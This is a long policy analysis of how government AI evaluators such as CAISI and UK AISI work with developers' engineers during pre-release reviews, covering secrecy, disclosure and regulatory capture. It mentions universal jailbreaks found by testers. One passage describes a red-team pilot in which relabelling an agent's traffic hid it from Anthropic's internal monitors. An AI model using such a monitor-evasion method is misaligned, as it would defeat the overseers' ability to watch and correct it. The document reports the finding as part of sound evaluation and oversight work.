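| Preliminary answers | Two or five calendar days before | The day before |
| Minutes | 30 calendar days after | Two working days after |
| Objections to the minutes | No set limit | Five working days after the meeting |
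| Answers to clarifying questions | 20 calendar days | Two working days |

Evaluators ask the questions at a technical briefing, whereas at an FDA meeting the company asks most of them. Any preliminary written answers would therefore come from the company, and its lawyers would have time to polish them. Evaluators could request written answers to factual questions, such as which checkpoint they are testing, and save questions about weaknesses and abandoned tests for the meeting.

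Drug companies have a strong reason to want accurate minutes of their meetings with the FDA, because they may spend years on a trial that FDA staff told them was acceptable. CAISI cannot approve a model, so AI developers get no comparable assurance from it. They may care less about the minutes of their briefings, unless the evaluators' conclusions will be public.

### From joint reports to silence

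In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes described the tasks, compared the scores with those of earlier models and warned that their findings were preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The institutes were especially frank in the o1 report about a problem with access. The version of the model they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and gave the model ways to recover from errors, but cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. They did not say whether OpenAI's engineers had helped to diagnose the problem.

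American reporting became much more restricted in 2026. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the May announcement of testing agreements with the three companies disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out President Trump's new executive order. Unnamed people familiar with the matter described the instruction to The Wall Street Journal, whose article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said CAISI was still testing models internally.

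Later events support their account. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and that in November the centre, by then informally answering to a White House office, was still not publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre. UK AISI still publishes research and some test results.

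### The framework and the refused records

The administration also did not publish the rules of the reviews. When it finished the August framework, an official said that the document was unclassified but that this didn't oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. Supporters of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

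On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the agencies refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

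The fullest public summary of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny. It describes the letter and an index of the records, which came to 60 pages.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
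| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The first row is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. If only parts of the framework are secret, the agencies would normally have to release the rest, but they said they could not reasonably separate any of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

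Protect Democracy did not ask for notes of technical briefings, so the case won't directly settle whether the public may see them. But the agencies' argument about the messages would easily extend to such notes. The agencies said the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and an engineer's account of how a classifier works is at least as sensitive.

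The Supreme Court held in 2019 that business information is confidential, and so exempt from disclosure requests, at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer with a written promise of confidentiality would have a strong case for exemption. The law firm Jenner & Block expected developers to rely on such terms to resist disclosure requests, and its *New AI Executive Order* called the June order's protections "critical".

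### What the system cards disclose

With CAISI silent, the public learns about American reviews mostly from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. These vary widely in how much they reveal about government testing.

In the preview card for GPT-5.6, dated 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a limited release at the government's request. The introduction to the full card, published on 9 July, does not include that passage. The full card's contents page has three headings for UK AISI's work, on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, but none for CAISI. The April card for GPT-5.5 had a separate section for each institute.

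The card may mention CAISI somewhere that its contents page doesn't show. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or officials may have asked the companies to leave out what it found.

The best example of disclosure is a short passage in the GPT-5.5 card about a universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in six hours. OpenAI reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, and that UK AISI couldn't check the repaired safeguards because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed all this without revealing how the attack worked. It didn't say whether its engineers and the testers had discussed the configuration problem while there was still time to fix it.

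### Reasons to keep briefings secret

The best reason to keep a briefing secret is that it could help an attacker. An engineer's explanation of which step of making a chemical weapon a model gets right is dangerous whoever reads it. A known weakness in a safeguard is dangerous until the company repairs it. OpenAI took one business day to do that for ChatGPT Agent, but UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 like those it had already reported, so some weaknesses may last for months.

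Trade secrets usually stay valuable for longer than a weakness remains unfixed. A description of how a company trains its classifiers could still be useful to a competitor long after the model is out of date.

Engineers who expect their words to be used in a lawsuit will probably say less, so the FDA's ban on recordings may help people speak freely. But engineers may also be more careful with the facts if they know someone will check what they said. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger in AI reviews.

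All these reasons apply much more strongly to a briefing's content than to the fact that it happened. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made a similar distinction when he told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the programme works.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out cannot know why. It also compares the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and METR its own analysis, yet outside researchers still couldn't tell whether the government's reviews test for that kind of failure. The comparison is a little unfair because neither publication dealt with classified tests, but it shows that a company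 can explain an embarrassing failure in detail fairly quickly.

Secrecy also puts some developers at a disadvantage. Semafor pointed out in August that companies outside the White House meeting might have to decide whether to join a review without having seen its terms. They would not know whether they were expected to send engineers, or what questions those engineers would have to answer.

### Publishing the fact, scope and effect

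A government could publish the fact that briefings took place, their subjects and their effect on the results, and keep the answers private. An invented statement might read:

> Between 2 and 27 March, evaluators held seven technical briefings with nine of the developer's staff about cyber safeguards, test tools and training data. Staff declined to answer three questions, all about training data. The evaluators sent the developer 14 findings. After the developer replied, they withdrew two because of faults in the tests and kept the other 12. They also repaired a tool, which raised one capability score. The developer fixed five weaknesses before release, and the evaluators retested four of the fixes.

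A statement like this about GPT-5.6 would have answered several basic questions that remain open, including how many experts OpenAI sent and how often the evaluators accepted its arguments. It would also have replaced Altman's "many changes" with a number and said how many of those changes CAISI checked. Readers still wouldn't know which behaviours OpenAI had defended.

An attacker would learn very little from the statement. It reveals that up to seven findings remained unfixed, but developers already acknowledge in system cards that determined experts can get past the safeguards. Trade secrets are safe as long as the subjects listed stay as broad as "training data". The nine employees are hard to identify from outside the company, though their colleagues will know who went.

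Findings about biological and chemical weapons need more caution. If a model is about to go on sale, even one sentence about an unresolved chemistry finding could lead someone to try the model for weapons work. The evaluators could leave such findings out of the count and say that a classified annex exists.

Counting findings could also distort the review. Evaluators may hesitate to withdraw a mistaken finding if they expect the public to see it as giving in to the company. The company may try to settle problems in conversation before they become formal findings. Evaluators can reduce the first effect by giving a reason for each withdrawal, and the second by counting from the first written notice.

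The main weakness is that readers cannot judge whether the evaluators were right to withdraw the two findings. Someone with access to the full record has to check. For an American review, that could be the Commerce Department's inspector general or cleared congressional staff, but they could check only if the evaluators had kept proper notes.

Other regulators already release information in stages. The FDA has 30 days after approving a drug with a new active ingredient to publish the documents behind its decision. These often include minutes of meetings with the company, with trade secrets blacked out. AI evaluators could similarly publish a short statement at release and more detail once the company has fixed the weaknesses or withdrawn the model.

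Britain also has a small precedent for such reporting. After Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also quotes his statement that the institute was in "daily conversation" with companies, including Anthropic. He could tell Parliament both facts without harming anyone's security, though he didn't report what effect the conversations had.

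### What reporting standards ask for

Several recent standards and laws cover parts of such a statement, but none of the best known appears to ask for all of it.

California's frontier AI law comes closest to requiring developers to report these briefings publicly. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could probably comply by naming the evaluators and describing their tests, without mentioning its own staff. It is also unclear whether a government body counts as a third party.

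The EU code of practice asks companies to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If an evaluator's report omits the briefings, the AI Office won't learn about them from that report.

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the methods of elicitation. A developer could follow it and disclose a test's final settings without disclosing that its own engineer had recommended them. AEF-1, from a group of private evaluators, covers independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. A rule on briefings would fit there, although AEF-1 is not mainly meant for government reviews.

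A reporting standard would need to add only the number and subjects of the briefings, the questions staff declined to answer, and the tests and findings that changed afterwards. UK AISI could include these in its next published evaluation if the developer agreed. CAISSI would first need permission to publish an evaluation.

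## How company experts affect the evaluators' independence

An evaluator's independence has at least four parts: choosing the tests, judging the results, publishing them, and being free from pressure by the institution above it. Some limits on independence have nothing to do with company experts. CAISSI needs permission to publish, for example, and an evaluator that is independent of the developer may still answer to officials who want a particular result. Even with full support from officials, an evaluator may see the model mainly as the developer's engineers describe it. A technical briefing can help or harm each of the four parts.

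### Tests, judgements, publication and superiors

Company engineers can give evaluators test ideas they might not have had, for example by admitting that the team never tested very long conversations. But these suggestions can also take up most of the schedule. If evaluators spend 15 of a review's 21 working days on weaknesses the company mentioned, they have six left for their own ideas. This can happen without bad intent, because engineers talk most about the parts they know. Evaluators can protect their independence by deciding part of the test plan before the first briefing and carrying it out regardless of what they hear.

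Evaluators' judgement is harder to protect because they need the company's explanations to interpret results, and its staff have more reason to correct mistakes that hurt the company than mistakes that help it. But evaluators who have questioned the engineers are better at rejecting weak excuses. If a company policy lead says that a classifier let a request through by design, an evaluator who already knows the classifier's threshold can check that claim.

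Engineers can point out which sentences in a draft would be useful to an attacker, so that the evaluators can cut those and release the rest. But the engineers may also ask for cuts that only spare the company embarrassment. Evaluators may also be unable to publish a fact they learned under a promise of secrecy, even though they could have published it if they had discovered it in a test.

A good briefing can also help evaluators stand up to their superiors, because an official who wants a model off the market then has to argue against specific technical evidence. But a company's executives can take a dispute directly to those superiors. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dealt directly with OpenAI and Anthropic about models tested by CAISI, which is part of his department.

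### The case for expert access

Supporters of expert access can argue that evaluators who lack inside knowledge underestimate models and overlook weak safeguards. On this view, developers have that knowledge, so access to their staff makes findings more accurate.

Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from a private assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR wrote that some would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In one case, the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled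 an agent's traffic and hid it.

METR had direct access to the systems as well as to company staff, so the pilot doesn't show how much the conversations contributed. Outsiders can also learn a lot without help, as McFadyen and colleagues did by giving models larger token budgets. Inside knowledge probably matters most when a problem comes from how a company has connected its systems, and less when evaluators can find the answer by using more computing power.

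The second step is true but incomplete. Charnock and colleagues add that the people who build and run safety systems may know things that nobody has written down. But an engineer can describe a system accurately without knowing its worst weakness. Anthropic's staff did not know about the flaws METR found, and the warning about Fable 5's safeguards came from Amazon.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that staff will share what they know and that evaluators can tell a helpful answer from a self-serving one. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A government could test it by giving two teams the same model, letting only one question the developer's staff, and comparing how well their findings held up after release. No government appears to have published such a comparison, so the argument rests on individual examples and on reasoning about how tests go wrong.

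### Three objections

The developer can choose what to explain in a briefing, and a detailed account of one safeguard may do more harm than no account if it draws testers away from another. Refusing briefings would not remove this danger, because the developer also chooses which documents to hand over and which version of the model to supply. In a briefing, evaluators can at least ask an engineer follow-up questions. They therefore have more reason to insist on choosing the topics and the people than to keep company staff out.

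Evaluators may also adopt the developer's assumptions. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) reports a former congressional staffer's view that companies prefer to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. An evaluator who spends a month with engineers who regard vulnerability research as harmless may gradually stop counting it as a risk.

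A developer could reply that its assumptions are often right and that evaluators have mistaken ones of their own. Someone who has never set a classifier's threshold might assume that the company considered every blocked request dangerous, which was not true of Fable 5. Contact with engineers corrects errors like this. But this argument applies only to questions of fact. Engineers can establish that safeguards fail 6% of the time, but they have no special authority to say whether 6% is acceptable.

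The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their access to future models. It adds that they could also soften critical conclusions if they expect hostile media coverage. Government evaluators in the United States are similarly vulnerable. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the agreements of May 2026 are voluntary, and companies can leave them at any time.

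There is some evidence against this objection. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, yet it kept reporting jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI published that fact. One example can't show how many findings other evaluators withheld, but it does show that an evaluator can report findings that are unwelcome to a developer without ending their relationship.

American developers also need the government's goodwill. After the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, every company had to consider that refusing to cooperate might hurt it. But CAISI's scientists had no power to keep a model off the market. If companies cooperate because they fear cabinet members, the scientists depend less on the companies and more on their own superiors.

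OpenAI's support for CAISI could also affect the centre's independence. In early June, weeks before the GPT-5.6 review became public, the company called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. It had also talked with administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. OpenAI may want a competent tester, and it may also prefer scientists it has worked with since 2024 to security officials who could slow its launches. Neither motive shows that CAISI was too lenient. But if the centre relies on OpenAI's lobbying to survive, it has another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

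### What research on regulatory capture has found

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Influence alone is therefore not capture. If an evaluator drops a finding after a company engineer proves it wrong, the company has influenced the review, but the public is better off.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six most common answers. The last column is an inference about model reviews, which the study did not cover.

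| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What it could look like in a technical briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The company suggests which risks deserve testing |
| Advocacy | 13 | Staff argue for a release date while explaining the model |
| Academic capture | 10 | Evaluators use test methods from research that the company funded |
| Information management | 9 | An engineer leaves out a bad internal result |
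| Status | 7 | Evaluators defer to a famous researcher |
| Media capture | 7 | No obvious equivalent |

These numbers measure what worried the experts, not how often each channel works. The researchers did not choose the experts at random or interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not believe that US AI policy was captured, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence. The interviews took place months before the US government signed its first testing agreements, so the experts could not have been describing briefings like those of 2026.

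None of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some researchers believe happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. But many thought this kind of cultural influence would be very hard to prevent with specific rules. Daily contact between scientists and engineers seems more likely to produce it than an occasional meeting with a lobbyist.

Newer research gives more cause for concern. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Ten were prominent cases of people moving between government and industry. But 25 of the articles came from a collection about regulation and capture, and the other 75 all came from Reuters. Two people read each article, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common before discussing their disagreements. The researchers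 call their work descriptive and do not claim to measure how far capture occurs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one type of capture, in which companies control the information regulators receive. They found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* make this possible. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

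This is evidence that companies do not dominate every exchange with officials. It applies less to briefings, because anyone can read a public comment and submit a different view, while an engineer at a briefing speaks with no rival or critic in the room. Much of what the engineer offers is also the company's unpublished knowledge, which a count of citations would miss.

### CAISSI's money, leaders and superiors

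The American centre, CAISI, has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The Next Web put CAISI's staff at fewer than 200, but the real number is probably far lower, because its $10 million a year would pay 200 people only $50,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

An evaluation centre with a small budget depends more on company briefings. Its scientists could find the best settings for a model by trying many of them, write new tasks that no company has seen, or pay a second specialist to rescore disputed answers. All of this is expensive, while advice from the company's engineers is free. Evaluators who are short of money may therefore accept an explanation they would otherwise have tested, even if no engineer tries to mislead them.

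The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days in the job. Tom's Hardware reported that Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the position. It also cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, given the company's dispute with the administration.

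His successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the administration gave no reason. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration had by then lost three heads of AI testing in about a year. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when the head of NIST was also its acting director.

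A director who may last only a few months would find it hard to defend an unwelcome finding if a company or a cabinet secretary objected to it. No one has reported that a director changed a result under pressure, but the centre has stopped publishing its results, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if one had.

Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to report to them, according to CNA's summary of a story in The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated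 Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that politics could affect decisions on matters such as biological weapons, or that officials could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June lend some support to the second view. The directive to Anthropic came only a day after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and scientists with direct access to the White House might have had a chance to explain what the bypass did before officials acted.

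But the same officials also negotiate over the models. Researchers from Cairncross's office took part in the June talks with Anthropic, and Cairncross was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. If the centre's leaders report to him, their superior has a position to defend in a dispute that their tests are supposed to inform.

Lutnick was in a similar position in June, when he restricted Anthropic's models and then lifted the controls. Anthropic says researchers from his department praised the safeguards. They may have been willing to contradict him, or they may have given an opinion that suited him once he wanted a settlement. The dates and results of their tests would help show which is more likely, but neither the government nor Anthropic has published them.

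### Hiring people from the developers

A government can hire some of a company's engineers instead of questioning them. The Next Web noted, in connection with Burns, that evaluators and the people they evaluate come from the same pool of talent.

A government evaluator who used to work for an AI developer knows how these companies train and test models, which internal records usually exist, and when an answer sounds evasive. This knowledge makes briefings more productive but can't replace them, because someone who left OpenAI a year ago may not know how its current classifiers work, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from using what they remember.

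Hiring also creates conflicts of interest. The simplest is financial. A single test result could affect the value of an evaluator's shares in a former employer. Four of the ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues found involved officials who still had a stake in a company while in office. Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity. Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to remove, and so is an evaluator's resentment if they left on bad terms.

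An evaluator who hopes to join a developer later also has a conflict of interest, even if they have never worked in the industry. An engineer they meet at a briefing may one day sit on the panel that interviews them. Waiting periods between jobs would reduce this problem but would also make government work less attractive to people who could earn far more at a company. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered in AI. One said that government ethics offices review conflicts in AI less rigorously than in older fields because they don't know the industry well enough.

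The most practical rule is to let former employees help plan tests and question staff, but not judge their old employer's results. This would leave a small team with few people to judge some models. If two of its six cyber specialists came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, only four could judge each company's model, and only two could compare both.

On balance, hiring from developers is worth the risk for a centre that otherwise depends on company staff for basic technical advice. The treatment of Burns makes such hiring harder, because he had dealt with the financial conflict and still lost the job. Other researchers now have reason to wonder whether selling their shares would be enough.

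### Developers that cannot keep experts in Washington

A company with 20 safety engineers that sends two of them to Washington for a 30-day review loses a tenth of its team for that time, probably just before a launch. A company with several hundred would hardly notice two missing. Evaluators reviewing the large company's model can get an answer in an hour, while those reviewing the small company's model may have to wait until its only classifier expert is free. If they run out of time, the evaluators may report more uncertainty about the small company's model even if it is equally safe.

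Large companies also had an early advantage in learning the rules. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed its August framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The groups argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else has to guess what the rules are.

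The briefings could add to this advantage by shaping what evaluators regard as normal. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies often present their own practices as the standard for responsible behaviour, knowing that rivals with other designs or fewer resources will struggle to comply. If CAISSI's scientists learn about safeguards mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, they may expect every developer to have similar classifiers. A smaller company that removed dangerous material from its training data might have a safe model but still appear to lack safeguards.

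The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so it would exclude most small developers and all open ones, which would limit the problem. One economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulation keeping out competitors make little sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is weaker for a company that can raise the money for one large model but has only a few people who understand the model's safeguards.

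Most of the remedies are cheap. Evaluators can send every developer the same opening questions, accept video calls, visit small companies, and give them more time to answer without counting the delay against them. None of this requires a developer to have a permanent office in Washington. A common list of questions would also make it easier to compare large companies' answers.

### What each remedy would fix

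The proposals for protecting evaluators' independence address different weaknesses, so a government that adopts only one will leave others untouched.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| More in-house experts | Evaluators accept explanations they can't check | Access still depends on the company |
| Second opinions from rivals | The developer gives a one-sided account | Rivals have their own commercial interests |
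| Second opinions from outside assessors | Evaluators share a blind spot with the developer | Assessors may need the developer's goodwill |
| Separating those briefed from those who judge | Evaluators adopt the company's assumptions | The company still chooses what to explain |
| Secure funding | Evaluators rely on free help, and officials can threaten their budget | Officials can still block publication |
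| Legal powers over developers | A company can withhold access | Officials may misuse the powers |

A rival's engineers may be the only people outside a developer who fully understand its technical arguments. Amazon, which builds its own models, showed in June how useful a competitor's testing can be when it found a bypass, but Anthropic and other companies gave very different accounts of how serious the bypass was. A rival has reason to exaggerate, and no developer wants a competitor to inspect its unreleased model. Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking rivals general questions, such as whether running a classifier on every message is really impractical, without saying who made the claim.

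Outside assessors have fewer commercial reasons to find fault but may depend just as much on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss funding arrangements that would separate who pays from who evaluates. Assessors would then no longer fear losing a client, but they could still fear losing access. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger role for independent assessors, but the conflict they describe is real.

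Evaluation centres could have different people attend the briefings and judge the results. This would extend the idea of rescoring by an absent colleague to the whole review, and it needs no new law. Two evaluators could question the engineers and pass on only the confirmed facts in writing to two others, who would score the tests and send any further questions through the first pair. Some understanding would be lost, and a centre with one biology specialist can't use that person in both roles. More money for CAISSI would therefore make this separation possible in subjects where it now isn't.

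Legal powers would most directly address evaluators' reliance on developers' goodwill, but recent American laws mostly don't give such powers to government scientists. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that gives independent verification bodies official status but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

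Under that bill, developers could no longer decline an assessment. But the department that restricted Fable 5 would control the licences, so assessors might worry about displeasing the Commerce Secretary instead of the developer. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the licensing body a right to publish its findings and a director with a fixed term. A president might go to court to challenge limits on dismissing the director. The right to publish would be easier to defend, and it would force officials who wanted to change a finding to do so in public.
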